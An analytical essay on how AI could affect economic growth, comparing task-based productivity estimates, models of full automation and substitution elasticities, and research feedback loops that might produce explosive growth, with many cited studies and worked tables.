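The approximation introduces little error into the published estimates. Acemoglu's figure is small because AI affects only 4.6% of the economy in his calculation, not because of the theorem. If people need tasks in fixed proportions, AI that did that 4.6% for free would raise output by only 4.8%. In the invented case, however, the answer depends more on how people respond to the savings than on the size of the savings, and the method cannot determine that response.

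The gap between the last two columns illustrates Baumol's growth disease, named after the economist William Baumol. When an industry improves quickly, its products get cheaper and its share of spending shrinks, so the economy depends more on industries that improve slowly. The OECD slides give the example of US computer and electronics manufacturing, where productivity rose by around 800% between 1995 and 2007 while the industry's share of the economy fell from 2.2% to 1.7%. The industry raised national productivity by roughly 4.8% if its growth is weighted by its initial share, or 4.3% if weighted by the average of the two shares.

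This problem could be more severe with AI, because its gains are concentrated in finance, software and professional services. Clients may want only so much legal advice, however cheap it becomes. For this reason, Filippucci and colleagues find larger national gains when AI combines with robots and also speeds up physical work. The *Supplemental Appendix* to Filippucci, Gal and Schief's 2026 paper shows that keeping workers in the fast-improving industries would make the national gain smaller, because those industries could sell the additional output only by cutting prices even further.

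### The experiments are out of date

The same appendix reviews seven studies of how much AI improves people's work. The last column converts each result into additional output. For example, a 40% cut in time lets someone finish 67% more tasks per hour.

| Work and period | Reported effect | Equivalent rise in output |
|---|---|---|
| Customer service, 2020–2021 | 15% more output | 15% |
| Programming, June 2022 | 56% less time | 126% |
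| Professional writing, 2022 | 40% less time | 67% |
| Business consulting, 2023 | 39% better answers | 39% |
| Emails and reading tasks, 2023 | 29% less time | 41% |
| Programming, September 2022 to December 2023 | 26% more output | 26% |
| Programming, September to October 2023 | 53% more output (log scale) | 70% |

The reported effects average 37%, or 31% without the programming studies, which is close to the 30% that the OECD team assumes. The converted effects average about 55%, or 41% without programming. (The appendix gives 57% instead of 55%, which does not match its own entries.) Using 55% instead of 30% would nearly double the OECD results. The conversion matters less for Acemoglu because his formula uses cost savings, and 40% less time is a 40% saving in labour costs.

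All seven studies ended by December 2023, and the customer service data predate ChatGPT. The studies tested assistants that suggested text or code to a person who controlled each step. None of them measured AI agents that can work for hours on a programming job and test the result themselves, as agents could by 2026. The exposure ratings are also dated. They describe language models as of 2023, with a second, higher rating for models with additional software built around them. That software is now common, so the higher rating is the better starting point for a new estimate.

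More recent data on how people use AI lead to a much larger figure. *AI Economics*, a 2026 blog post, compares Acemoglu's estimate with one from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Anthropic applied the same accounting framework to records of work done with Claude and estimated a gain of 0.7–1.8 percentage points a year. The records cover current systems and a wide range of jobs. But people presumably give Claude the tasks where it helps most, so the savings may not carry over to other work. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in a high number.

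Better models alone are not enough to rebut Acemoglu's point about hard tasks. Most of the experiments concern work that someone can finish in one sitting and a researcher can easily grade. A larger saving on such work is weak evidence about jobs in which success takes months to judge.

### New products and discoveries

A fixed list of tasks can show existing work getting cheaper, but it omits medicines and services that do not exist yet. It also leaves out faster research, which could keep raising productivity long after firms have automated today's tasks.

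Acemoglu leaves these gains out partly because he doubts that AI-driven science will raise output much within his ten-year horizon. He also warns that some new tasks may do harm. For example, designing algorithms that manipulate people online adds to measured output but makes people worse off, so counting it as growth would overstate the benefit of AI.

Aghion and Bunel reply that AI can automate the production of ideas as well as goods, and they regard their own estimate as a possible lower bound because it omits this. Their examples are AlphaFold, an AI system for research on proteins, and GNoME, which proposes new materials. They say the effect is hard to quantify, since proposing millions of materials achieves little until laboratories have tested them. They also say that the few large firms that control much of the data and computing power AI needs could slow growth by keeping out competitors,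 as Aghion and Bunel think happened after the digital boom of the 1990s.

The ten-year horizon is a reasonable defence for medicines and materials, which take years to test and manufacture, but a weaker one for software, which can reach millions of users within weeks. Harmful products are a reason to value some growth below its market price, but not evidence that the growth will be small.

### Why ten years of growth do not predict the eleventh

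Acemoglu's calculation only compares productivity at the end of the decade with what it would have been without AI. It doesn't determine whether productivity then stops rising, keeps rising at the same pace or rises faster, so the gain is not an estimate of growth beyond the decade, even when it is expressed per year.

Aghion and Bunel expect automating existing work to bring a one-time gain in the level of output, complete once the whole economy has adopted AI. They expect only automating research to raise growth permanently. The OECD projections suggest that adoption will take longer than ten years, since between 40% and 70% of US firms would still not use AI in their core business in 2034. If those firms eventually adopted it and benefited as much as the earlier adopters, the total gain would be 1.7 to 3.3 times the ten-year figure.

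Electricity had almost no effect on productivity for about thirty years after its invention, because factories kept the layout they had used for water and steam power. Growth in output per worker in Europe then rose from 1.8% a year before the First World War to 3.1% between 1921 and 1932, then fell to 1.4% in the years after. An accurate ten-year forecast of electricity's effect, made when it was invented, would have been close to zero and would not have indicated the boom of the 1920s. A forecast that extended the growth of the 1920s into the 1930s would have been too high.

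## When machines replace labour: the parameters that produce explosive growth

Economists who estimate AI's effect task by task find that it adds at most about two percentage points a year to growth, because people still do most of the work in these estimates. Forecasts of 20–30% growth a year assume full automation, in which machines can do every task needed for production and human labour no longer limits output. How much growth follows depends on how easily machines replace people, what the machines cost and how many tasks people still have to do.

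### More machines for the same number of people

A production function gives the output that an economy gets from its capital (buildings, equipment, computers) and its labour. A common form is

Y = [a × K^ρ + (1 − a) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is output, K is capital and L is labour, each as a multiple of today's level, and a is capital's share of income, about 0.35. The number ρ sets the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1 / (1 − ρ), which measures how easily capital and labour can replace each other. At σ = 0, firms need the two in fixed proportions. At σ = 1, the formula becomes K^0.35 × L^0.65.

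The table shows output, as a multiple of today's, when capital grows and the number of workers stays the same.

| Elasticity of substitution | Capital × 2 | Capital × 10 | Capital × 100 | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.21 | 1.46 | 1.53 | 1.54 |
| 1 | 1.27 | 2.2 | 5.0 | None |
| 2 | 1.31 | 3.1 | 17 | None |
| Perfect substitutes | 1.35 | 4.2 | 36 | None |

With an elasticity of 0.5, a hundredfold increase in machines raises output by only 53%, since nobody is free to run most of them.

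Machines also wear out, so the capital stock grows only if investment exceeds the cost of replacing them:

growth of capital = saving rate × output per unit of capital − depreciation

*GATE* (2025), the research institute Epoch AI's model of AI automation, gives rough figures for the world. People save 27% of output, 6% of capital wears out each year, and the capital stock is worth $450 trillion, or 4.5 years of output. Each dollar of capital therefore yields 22 cents of output a year, of which people save 6 cents, just enough to replace the capital that wears out. (Epoch AI calculated the stock by assuming this balance.) If capital grows and the workforce does not, output per dollar of capital falls below 22 cents, investment no longer replaces all the capital that wears out, and the stock shrinks back.

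Growiec and Prettner note that this is why an economy with an elasticity of 1 or less cannot keep growing through investment alone. It also needs technology that makes each worker more productive. With an elasticity above 1, investment can be enough, but only if the machines produce enough output to replace themselves as they wear out.

### Output in proportion to capital

Under full automation, an economy that builds machines is also building its workforce. Doubling capital then doubles output, so output per unit of capital, A, stays constant however large the stock becomes. Output grows as fast as capital:

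growth = saving rate × A − depreciation

With 27% saving and 6% depreciation, 30% growth requires each dollar of capital to produce $1.33 of output a year (A = 1.33, since 0.27 × 1.33 − 0.06 = 0.30), six times as much as today. At today's 22 cents, growth would be about zero, and even a society that consumed nothing would reach only 16%. Explosive growth therefore requires machines that cost little relative to what they produce, as well as being able to replace labour.

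The same world figures indicate how cheap. Suppose that investors can buy a machine that does everything an average worker does. There are about 3.6 billion workers, who produce roughly $100 trillion a year, or $28,000 each. With an elasticity of 1 between ordinary capital and work, yearly output in trillions of dollars is

100 × (ordinary capital / $450 trillion)^0.35 × (machine workers / 3.6 billion)^0.65

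Output is highest when machine workers make up 65% of capital and ordinary buildings and equipment make up the rest. The next table gives the resulting growth rates, newly calculated from these inputs.

| Price of one machine worker | Yearly output per dollar of capital | Yearly growth |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $2.68 | 66% |
| $3,000 | $1.31 | 29% |
| $5,000 | $0.94 | 19% |
| $10,000 | $0.60 | 10% |
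| $30,000 | $0.29 | 2% |

Growth of about 30% requires machine workers that cost around $3,000 each. A copy of a computer program might cost less than that to run, while a robot that can repair pipes might cost far more. But a robot that works around the clock does the hours of about four people, so a $12,000 robot would count as $3,000 per worker. If machine workers wore out faster and lasted only five years, growth in the $3,000 row would be about 20% instead of 29%.

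### Where 20–30% a year comes from

Growiec and Prettner divide production into hardware, which does everything physical, and software, which supplies the instructions and includes human thinking as well as computer programs. Production needs both, so thinking limits output as long as people have to do some of it. Once programs can do all the thinking, the economy can expand its supply by building computers. Hardware and software then both grow with capital, and output becomes proportional to capital. The equations leave out human manual work.

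Growiec and Prettner take their 20–30% growth rate from the historical growth of computing hardware under Moore's Law, the long trend towards cheaper and denser chips. They assume that growth of the whole economy catches up with that rate. Their theory implies that growth would rise with the saving rate, but it does not determine the growth rate itself. Their benchmark is general-purpose computers and robots. The computing power behind the leading AI systems has recently grown much faster.

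A fully automated economy could grow more slowly or more quickly than this history suggests. Computing grew so fast while it was a small part of the economy and the rest of the economy paid for it. A fully automated economy has to pay for all its machines out of what they produce, so it needs an A of 0.96 for 20% growth and 1.33 for 30%. But falling machine prices could also push growth above 30%. In *GATE*, the number of computations per dollar initially rises by 27.5% a year. If machine workers got cheaper at that pace, their price would fall from $10,000 to $3,000 in under four and a half years, and growth would climb from 10% to 29% and keep rising. Epoch AI caps hardware efficiency at 100,000 times today's level, which would take about 40 years to reach at that pace.

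Ordinary capital, such as buildings and factories, does not follow Moore's Law. In the $3,000 row of the table, the economy runs on ordinary capital worth about three months of output, compared with four and a half years today. This is possible only because an elasticity of substitution of 1 lets extra machine workers make up for missing buildings and equipment without limit. Epoch AI cites estimates of this elasticity of 0.45 to 0.87 for the economy as a whole.

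The next table gives the highest growth rate that a 27% saving rate can sustain in the most favourable case, where machine workers cost nothing and only ordinary capital is scarce. The last column uses a capital stock equal to three years of output, which would fit a world economy growing at 3%.

| Elasticity between ordinary capital and work | Highest growth, capital of 4.5 years | Highest growth, capital of 3 years |
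|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 0% | 3% |
| 0.45 | 8% | 15% |
| 0.61 | 24% | 39% |
| 0.87 | No practical limit | No practical limit |

At the low end of the estimates, growth cannot reach 20% even if AI does all the work for free, unless people save more or ordinary capital improves. These estimates come from economies in which people did the work, so they may be a poor guide to one in which machines could redesign factories from scratch. Still, growth of 20–30% requires both full automation and an economy that can produce each unit of output with much less ordinary capital.

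Growiec and Prettner also assume that investment will relieve energy shortages, but at 30% annual growth, energy use would double every 2.3 years unless efficiency improved.

### The tasks that people still do

If automation is incomplete, the outcome depends on the tasks people still do. Suppose machines do 99% of tasks in unlimited quantity and people do the last 1%, which are essential to production. The table shows how far output can rise, depending on the elasticity of substitution between tasks and on whether displaced workers can move into the remaining jobs.

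| Elasticity between tasks | Output if workers move (today = 1) | Output if workers cannot move |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 100 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 464 | 4.6 |
| 0.5 | 10,000 | 100 |

These gains are large, but they have a ceiling. Once output reaches it, the economy grows only as fast as people get better at the 1% of tasks they still do, for example by 2% a year.

The time it takes to get there matters as much as the final share. With fixed proportions and workers who can move, a hundredfold rise over 20 years is growth of 23% a year, but over two centuries it is 2.3%. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones worked out the general case in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019). If machines take over a constant percentage of the remaining human tasks each year, long-run growth settles at

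growth = percentage of remaining tasks automated each year / (1 − σ)

With fixed proportions, automating 1% of the remaining tasks frees enough people to put 1% more on every other task, so output grows by 1%. A higher elasticity (σ) raises growth further because the economy can make more use of what machines produce cheaply. With σ = 0.5, automating 1% of the remaining tasks a year gives 2% growth. Machines would then do 99% of tasks after 460 years, with growth at an ordinary 2% throughout. Growth of 30% would require machines to take over 15% of the remaining tasks every year, which would automate more than three quarters of all work within a decade.

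Their model applies Baumol's growth disease to individual tasks. It explains how two centuries of automation could coincide with steady growth, but not why the percentage of tasks automated each year should stay constant. A technology that could learn any job would probably raise that percentage.

People may not want to give up some of the last tasks left to automate. Growiec and Prettner count political, military and business decisions among the tasks of production. In their account, if people keep making these decisions, slow human judgement limits the rest of production, so a growth explosion requires AI to take over the main ones. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) illustrates the strain on human decision-making with a thought experiment in which a century of technological change happens as usual but people are awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

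This makes the growth rate and the extinction risk hard to vary independently. A planner who limits the risk by keeping people in charge may also give up the 20–30% growth, so they should not compare the growth of a fully automated economy with the risk of a supervised one.

### Evidence on how easily AI replaces people

William Nordhaus tested whether explosive growth was approaching in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021). In his model, cheap computing leads to runaway growth only if it can easily replace other inputs. Before that happens, productivity should accelerate and capital's share of income should rise, among other signs. Most of the signs were absent, and he concluded that such growth was not near. The tests measure whether past computers replaced people easily. An AI system that could do tasks no computer had done before would change the answer, and his data end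 before such systems were in wide use.

Newer evidence comes from programming, which AI has changed more than most work. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They counted the code changes saved by developers who had adopted AI tools and by similar developers who had not. Saved changes rose by 40% with tools that complete a line of code, by 140% once developers also had agents that work in dialogue with them, and by 180% with agents that work on their own.

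Output that reached users rose much less than coding output. MIT Sloan reports that developers with AI tools started 50% more projects and published 30% more releases. Quartz (2026) reports a 741% rise in lines of code but a 20% rise in releases. In four app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found moderately more new apps but no rise in total usage. They attribute the gap to work that people still do in the production chain, and estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort.

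With σ = 0.25, extra coding can raise the number of releases only slightly. If coding accounts for 57% of the cost of making software, a 180% increase in coding produces 30% more releases. Unlimited coding would raise releases by only 33% from the same starting point, so nearly all the possible gain has already occurred.

The study cannot show whether AI will take over reviewing, testing and deciding what to build. Its elasticity applies while people do those jobs. If AI sped them up by 180% as well, releases would rise by 180%, however low the elasticity. A low elasticity increases the reward for automating the remaining steps, because each one limits the gains from speeding up the others. The results also do not show how a company organised around AI from the start would work. The unchanged app usage reflects a separate limit, because automating production does not give people more hours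 to spend on apps.

### How fast the machines improve

The history of automation offers another check on 20–30%. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) divides past productivity growth in important US industries between better machines and better workers. In the preliminary draft of March 2026, machines' productivity at a given task has grown at least three percentage points a year faster than people's. An earlier abstract, posted on the economics blog Marginal Revolution in February, gave a gap of at least five points on a slightly different measure.

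On this account, automation raises growth by moving tasks from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve quickly. If a tenth of all work moved to machines that improve three percentage points a year faster, annual growth would rise by 0.3 points at first and by less later, as those tasks became cheap. Moving all work would add three points, before counting any extra investment. Automation accounts for around half of past growth, according to Markus' Academy's summary of the two economists' talk, *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026).

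The figures depend on the assumption, stated in Jones and Tonetti's slides, that the tasks firms automate next are, on average, those with the highest labour costs. This is reasonable over decades, since firms save most by replacing their most expensive work. The assumption may fit language models less well, because they were good at some kinds of writing long before they could do many better-paid jobs.

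Jones and Tonetti's simulations of the future vary widely. According to *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), a critical essay, their paper suggests that AI could leave output just 4% higher by 2040, and that an explosion might be detectable some time after 2100. According to Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), growth reaches 13% by 2040 in the fastest scenario, where all machines improve at the pace of Moore's Law. The blogger expects at least 30% by then, because he thinks automation will come sooner than Jones and Tonetti allow. In the formula of Aghion, Jones and Jones, with σ = 0.5, growth of 13% corresponds to machines taking over 6.5% of the remaining human tasks each year, and growth of 30% corresponds to 15%. The blogger's figure is a personal forecast, but Jones and Tonetti's historical evidence cannot rule it out, because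 it includes no period in which machines could learn most kinds of office work.

### Explosive growth before full automation

In Epoch AI's GATE model, more computing power lets AI do more tasks, the extra output pays for more computing power, and a planner chooses each year how much to consume and how much to invest. These are the model's main inputs, with ρ converted into elasticities.

| Input | Default | Range |
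|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between labour tasks | 0.61 | 0.17–0.83 |
| Capital's share of income | 0.35 | 0.2–0.6 |
| Yearly depreciation of ordinary capital | 6.5% | 0.3–20% |
| Highest hardware efficiency (today = 1) | 100,000 | 1,000–10 million |
| Yearly discount rate | 5% | 3–7% |
| Curvature of utility | 1.45 | 1–6 |

In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) report that with the default inputs, growth exceeds 20% a year when AI can do 30% of tasks. Growth above 30% a year requires AI that can do 50–70% of tasks. They also ran the model with three obstacles at once: AI companies capture only part of the value of their research, investors see a 50% chance that automation will stop at 30% of tasks, and displaced workers never find other work. With these obstacles, growth is still 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks, and it becomes explosive around full automation.

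High growth at 30% automation mainly reflects the speed of the change, and is consistent with the remaining tasks holding the economy back. With GATE's elasticities, automating 30% of tasks can raise output by at most 80% until the economy adds more ordinary capital. That is growth of about 20% a year if spread over three years, or 6% a year over ten. The simulation starts in 2025 and has growth of 23% in 2027, a prediction that Potlogea and Ho themselves call extremely unlikely.

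The speed comes from investment. In the simulation, the world invests $25 trillion in AI in 2025. This is about a quarter of world output and 50 times the $500 billion commitment to OpenAI's Stargate data centres. If investors are cautious and companies capture only part of the value of their research, the share falls to about 15% of output, still far above actual investment. Potlogea and Ho cannot fully explain the gap. It makes the model weak evidence about when growth will accelerate, but the model is still useful for studying how growth responds once automation happens.

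Some of the model's simplifications also favour fast growth. In its announcement, also titled *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI acknowledges that the model lets AI replace workers at every task without needing robots or other equipment. GATE also assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between ordinary capital and labour, so digital workers can make up for scarce factories. Another omission favours slower growth: the model leaves out improvements in technologies other than AI, including any from automated research. The announcement gives growth during automation of 2 to 20 times the recent 3% a year, or roughly 6–60%, and Epoch AI advises against reading the results as precise predictions.

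*Explosive growth from AI automation* (Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, 2023) reviews the wider debate and presents three main arguments for explosive growth: AI workers can multiply much faster than people, rapid automation can itself raise output sharply, and output can grow more than in proportion to the workforce once new ideas are taken into account. Erdil and Besiroglu also consider nine objections, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and judge most of them unlikely to be decisive. They conclude that explosive growth is plausible if AI can replace most human labour, but that nobody should be highly confident of it. Potlogea and Ho similarly consider both a 1% and a 99% probability of growth above 30% this century too extreme.

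Even full replacement of workers does not produce explosive growth in every model. RAND, an American research organisation, simulated a world in which AI can completely replace workers and one in which it only assists them. Annual growth was on average 3.8 percentage points higher with full replacement (median 2.6). RAND treats this as an upper bound because it assumes the AI is safe and successfully deployed.

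The table applies the standard case to these results, treating each growth rate as if it began today and lasted forever. For the slow path of Jones and Tonetti, it spreads the 4% gain evenly over the years to 2040. For RAND, it adds the average difference to baseline growth of 2%, so the cutoff is the highest risk worth taking to move from AI that assists people to AI that replaces them.

| Estimate | Yearly growth | Cutoff, γ = 2 | Cutoff, γ = 1 |
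|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and Tonetti, slow path | 2.3% | 0.5% | 2% |
| RAND, average | 5.8% | 3.6% | 21% |
| Jones and Tonetti, fastest path | 13% | 5.3% | 44% |
| Growiec and Prettner | 20–30% | 5.9–6.3% | 56–67% |

With log utility, the acceptable risk depends heavily on whether automation becomes complete and how cheap the machines are. With γ = 2, growth of 6% a year already brings half the benefit of infinite consumption. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, machines would have to take over 3% of the remaining human tasks each year to produce that growth.

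## When AI speeds up research itself

When machines can do people's work, an economy grows faster by building more of them. If those machines also do research, they improve the technology that the whole economy uses, which raises output and funds more research. Whether growth then keeps accelerating depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

### Why human research limits growth

Economists often describe research with an equation that Charles Jones published in 1995. With T for the level of technology and R for research effort, both set to 1 today,

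yearly growth of technology = b × R^λ / T^β

The constant b is today's growth rate. The exponent λ measures how much a larger research effort adds, and it falls below 1 when researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 2, each doubling of technology cuts growth to a quarter unless research effort rises. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites studies finding that steady progress requires ever more effort in industries from agriculture to semiconductors.

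Growth stays constant only if R^λ rises as fast as T^β, so in the long run

growth of technology = (λ/β) × growth of research effort

The ratio λ/β gives the returns to research. With returns of 0.5, technology grows by 2% a year only if research effort grows by 4%. Growth of 10% would require research effort to grow by 20% a year, doubling the number of researchers every three and a half years. Whatever the returns are, raising growth from 2% to 10% requires research effort to grow five times as fast. Jones's remark about the number of researchers that 10% growth would need is based on this arithmetic. A country can train more scientists for a while, but the size of its population eventually limits their number.

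### When the loop accelerates

An economy can buy AI researchers with its output. Suppose AI does all research, society spends a fixed share of output on it, and output rises in step with technology. Research effort then also rises in step with technology, and the equation becomes

yearly growth of technology = b × T^(λ − β)

If returns to research are above 1, each improvement makes possible more than enough extra research to offset the greater difficulty of the next one, so growth accelerates. Growth stays constant if returns are exactly 1 and fades if they are below 1.

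Growth can also settle at a higher rate when returns are below 1, provided that something outside the loop keeps increasing research effort. If these outside inputs grow at n a year, growth settles at

returns × n / (1 − returns)

Without the loop in which AI speeds up research, technology's growth rate would be returns multiplied by outside growth (n). With returns of 0.8 and outside growth of 2.5% a year, technology grows by 2% a year without the loop and 10% with it. The lasting 10% growth in Jones's calculation is therefore possible without an explosion, but it requires returns fairly close to 1.

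Investment makes acceleration easier. If 35% of income goes to capital, extra buildings and equipment eventually make output grow 1.54 times (1/0.65) as fast as technology, and the research budget grows with output. Research returns of 0.65 are then enough for acceleration.

The next table leaves out this effect and compares three cases that differ only in the returns to research. In each, λ is 1, growth jumps to 10% when AI takes over research, and consumption rises in step with technology. Growth never falls below the ordinary 2%. The last two columns give the acceptable-risk cutoffs, newly calculated for the standard case.

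| Returns to research | Growth after 10 years | Growth after 19 years | Consumption after 19 years (today = 1) | Cutoff, γ = 2 | Cutoff, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | 3.4% | 2.9 | 3.1% | 9% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 6.7 | 4.9% | 36% |
| 2 | 20% | 200% | 400 | 5.5% | Any risk below 100% |

In the last case, consumption becomes infinite after 20 years. With γ = 2, that raises the cutoff by only 0.6 percentage points compared with constant growth. With log utility, the cutoff depends almost entirely on the returns to research, but the 100% figure assumes that growth never reaches a physical limit. If the acceleration ended after a hundredfold rise in consumption and growth then returned to 2%, the cutoff would be 32%, lower than if growth stayed at 10% forever.

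With returns of 0.8, growth would fall from 10% to 8% over the first decade, and with returns of 1.25 it would rise to 12.5%. A few years of ordinary economic fluctuations could easily hide that difference, so early data might not show which case applies.

### Davidson's forecast of 2021

Tom Davidson, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, applied this reasoning to world history in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021). For most of history, higher output fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output further. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) describes a 1993 study by Michael Kremer that found growth roughly proportional to population over the last million years. This feedback loop broke when richer families began to have fewer children. AI could restore it, because an economy can turn extra output into more AI researchers without waiting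 for a new generation to grow up.

Davidson weighed this account against a simpler one, in which growth continues at about the pace of the last 150 years, and against the possibility that economists understand growth too poorly to favour either. He tentatively gave a 30% chance that world growth would exceed 30% a year for a ten-year period before 2100. That number was his judgement about which account to trust, made before ChatGPT and without measurements of AI doing research. The historical evidence is also weak, since figures for ancient output and population are rough reconstructions. But his argument raised the question of whether the returns to research are high enough to produce growth this fast once AI supplies the effort, and later papers try to answer it with data.

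### Several kinds of research at once

AI progress depends on better software and better chips. An improvement in either provides more AI labour for research on both, which changes the condition for acceleration.

If AI does all the research on both software and chips, the loop accelerates when the returns in the two fields add up to more than 1. If each field has returns of 0.6, neither could sustain acceleration alone, but together they can. A partly automated field also contributes, in proportion to AI's share of the research effort. Suppose, for illustration, that software research has returns of 0.9 and is fully automated, while chip research has returns of 4 and AI accounts for only 5% of the effort. The sum is 0.9 + 0.05 × 4 = 1.1, just above the threshold.

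*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) develops the general version, with many research fields and an economy that finances them. Growth becomes explosive if the technological and economic loops together overcome diminishing returns. The strengths of all the links form a matrix whose dominant eigenvalue, a measure of the loops' combined strength, must exceed 1. The four economists put the economic condition more simply in World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*: each dollar spent on running AI must ultimately return more than a dollar of output.

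Their simulation, calibrated to trends in AI progress, reaches a singularity within six years of AI taking over all software research and 5% of research in other sectors. Tasks that AI cannot yet do don't prevent this if automation advances quickly enough. The 5% figure is the more surprising part, since it means people could still do most of the work in laboratories and factories. But the simulation assumes the full automation of software research, and a steady trend in AI progress so far is weak evidence about how the feedback loops would behave at growth rates nobody has observed.

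Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025) considered software alone, comparing its pace of improvement with the growth in researchers needed to sustain it. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, they find that software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown, which implies returns above 1. Dramatically better systems could then follow within months of full automation, even with a fixed supply of chips. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes the same test and explores a reason the explosion might come later than the test suggests. A million researchers working side by side may achieve much less than a thousand working a thousand times as long, because some discoveries have to come before others. In Jones's equation, that means λ is lower when the research workforce expands suddenly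 than it was during the gradual growth of the past.

Forethought, a research organisation, has also estimated the odds for each loop in isolation in *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate*: about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. These judgements accompany a qualitative argument, so the ranking is more informative than the percentages. The strongest loops are also the slowest, since they involve building factories.

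### The time each round takes

In the equations so far, improvement is continuous. In practice, an AI company has to design a system, train it and put it to work before that system can help with the next one. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time and shows that it determines whether growth can become infinite at a finite date.

If each round takes at least some minimum time, only finitely many rounds fit in any finite period. Each round adds a finite amount of capability, so capability stays finite. A singularity therefore needs infinitely many rounds in a finite time, which means the rounds must shorten fast enough for their lengths to have a finite sum. The capability gained per round can stay constant or even decline, as long as the total grows without limit.

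In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff considered AI researchers who need two years to double the speed of computers and then work twice as fast on the new machines. The next doubling takes them one year, and the one after that takes six months. At this pace, infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. But if no doubling could take less than a month, growth would level off at one doubling a month, which would still be extraordinary but not infinite.

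Ord thinks the generation time is highly unlikely to come arbitrarily close to zero. He thinks explosive growth would more likely be faster than exponential without reaching infinity. Models in this field usually measure how cheaply AI can do a human researcher's work. He notes that they leave out improvements in the intelligence of each AI system, so they may underestimate what the feedback loop can do.

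Whether growth is infinite or merely explosive hardly matters for the choice between growth and extinction risk. In the case with returns of 2, if each round of research lasts a year, consumption rises 53-fold in 20 years instead of becoming infinite. With γ = 2, the cutoff is then 5.2% instead of 5.5%. With log utility, the planner would still accept any risk short of certainty, because growth would eventually outrun the discount rate.

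### How strong the loop is now

Full automation lies ahead, so Cunningham and colleagues, nine economists, ask whether the partial automation of today already sustains acceleration. They measure AI capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Acceleration sustains itself, without more researchers or chips, if the product of three numbers exceeds 1:

returns to research × gain in research effort per index point × index points gained from better algorithms

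The first number is set at about 1, because research inputs and algorithmic efficiency have both tripled each year. Algorithmic efficiency means how little computing power a company needs to train a system of a given capability. The third number is about 6.5, meaning that a 1% rise in efficiency adds 0.065 points to the index. The second number must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that one extra index point has to make AI research at least 15% more productive.

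The paper estimates the actual gain by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with the later Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's staff reported getting four times as much done with AI. If that gain built up evenly over the 16 points, each point added 9%, roughly 60% of the required amount. Reaching the threshold would have taken a roughly tenfold gain over those 16 points.

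Even 9% may be too high. The fourfold figure comes from employees' own impressions, and Cunningham and colleagues think it very likely overstates the gain. A broader survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would imply only 2–4% per point. Research also needs computing power, so when people work faster, total research effort rises by less than their own output does.

But averaging over 16 points could hide a loop that has recently become stronger. If all of the fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, each would have added about twice the average, enough to exceed the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues also expect the gain per point to be rising. They cite OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research computing power used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. That growth shows that researchers value AI much more than before,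 but not how much faster AI makes them.

The estimate of the returns to research matters just as much. The table below shows how the threshold changes across published estimates of algorithmic progress, still assuming that research inputs triple each year.

| Yearly growth of algorithmic efficiency | Returns to research | Gain needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3 times | 1 | 15% |
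| 3.5 times | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10 times | 2.1 | 7% |

With the highest estimate of returns, 2.1, the current gain of 9% would already be enough for the loop to sustain itself. That combination is doubtful, though, because the figure for research inputs predates companies' heavy use of AI in their own research. If inputs have also grown faster since then, the returns are lower than 2.1. On the available data, the loop probably does not yet sustain itself, but the margin is smaller than the uncertainty in the inputs.

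The two approaches conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Under full automation, research effort rises one for one with software efficiency, so the loop accelerates whenever returns exceed 1. Cunningham and colleagues estimate returns at almost exactly 1, which is consistent with Forethought's 50% odds for the software loop. They find no self-sustaining acceleration now mainly because better algorithms still raise research effort much less than one for one.

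Even if the loop crosses the threshold, it might not stay there. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. Current agents take the low-hanging fruit, so their first gains may be a poor guide to how they would do on harder improvements. A similar problem arises when AI improves only one part of a system. If two processes each use half the computing power, eliminating the computing needs of one can at most double overall efficiency. Growth would accelerate only until the other process became the limit.

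### From better software to a richer economy

The algorithmic efficiency of AI software has tripled each year while the economy has grown at its usual pace. For that rate of progress to raise output growth from 2% to 10%, each 1% gain in efficiency would have to raise output by about 0.07%. If each 1% gain raised output by only 0.005%, even software progress five times as fast would add less than three percentage points to growth.

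Cunningham and colleagues represent this with narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, and broad capabilities, which help to produce everything else. Only the narrow ones need to improve for the software loop to continue. They could pull ahead of the broad ones if AI improved quickly at coding and mathematics, where results are easy to check, but slowly at the hard-to-judge tasks that Acemoglu emphasises. Progress in narrow capabilities could also spill over to broad ones, for instance if AI discovered a method for learning any job from a few examples. Until that happens, the economic gain depends on several other steps.

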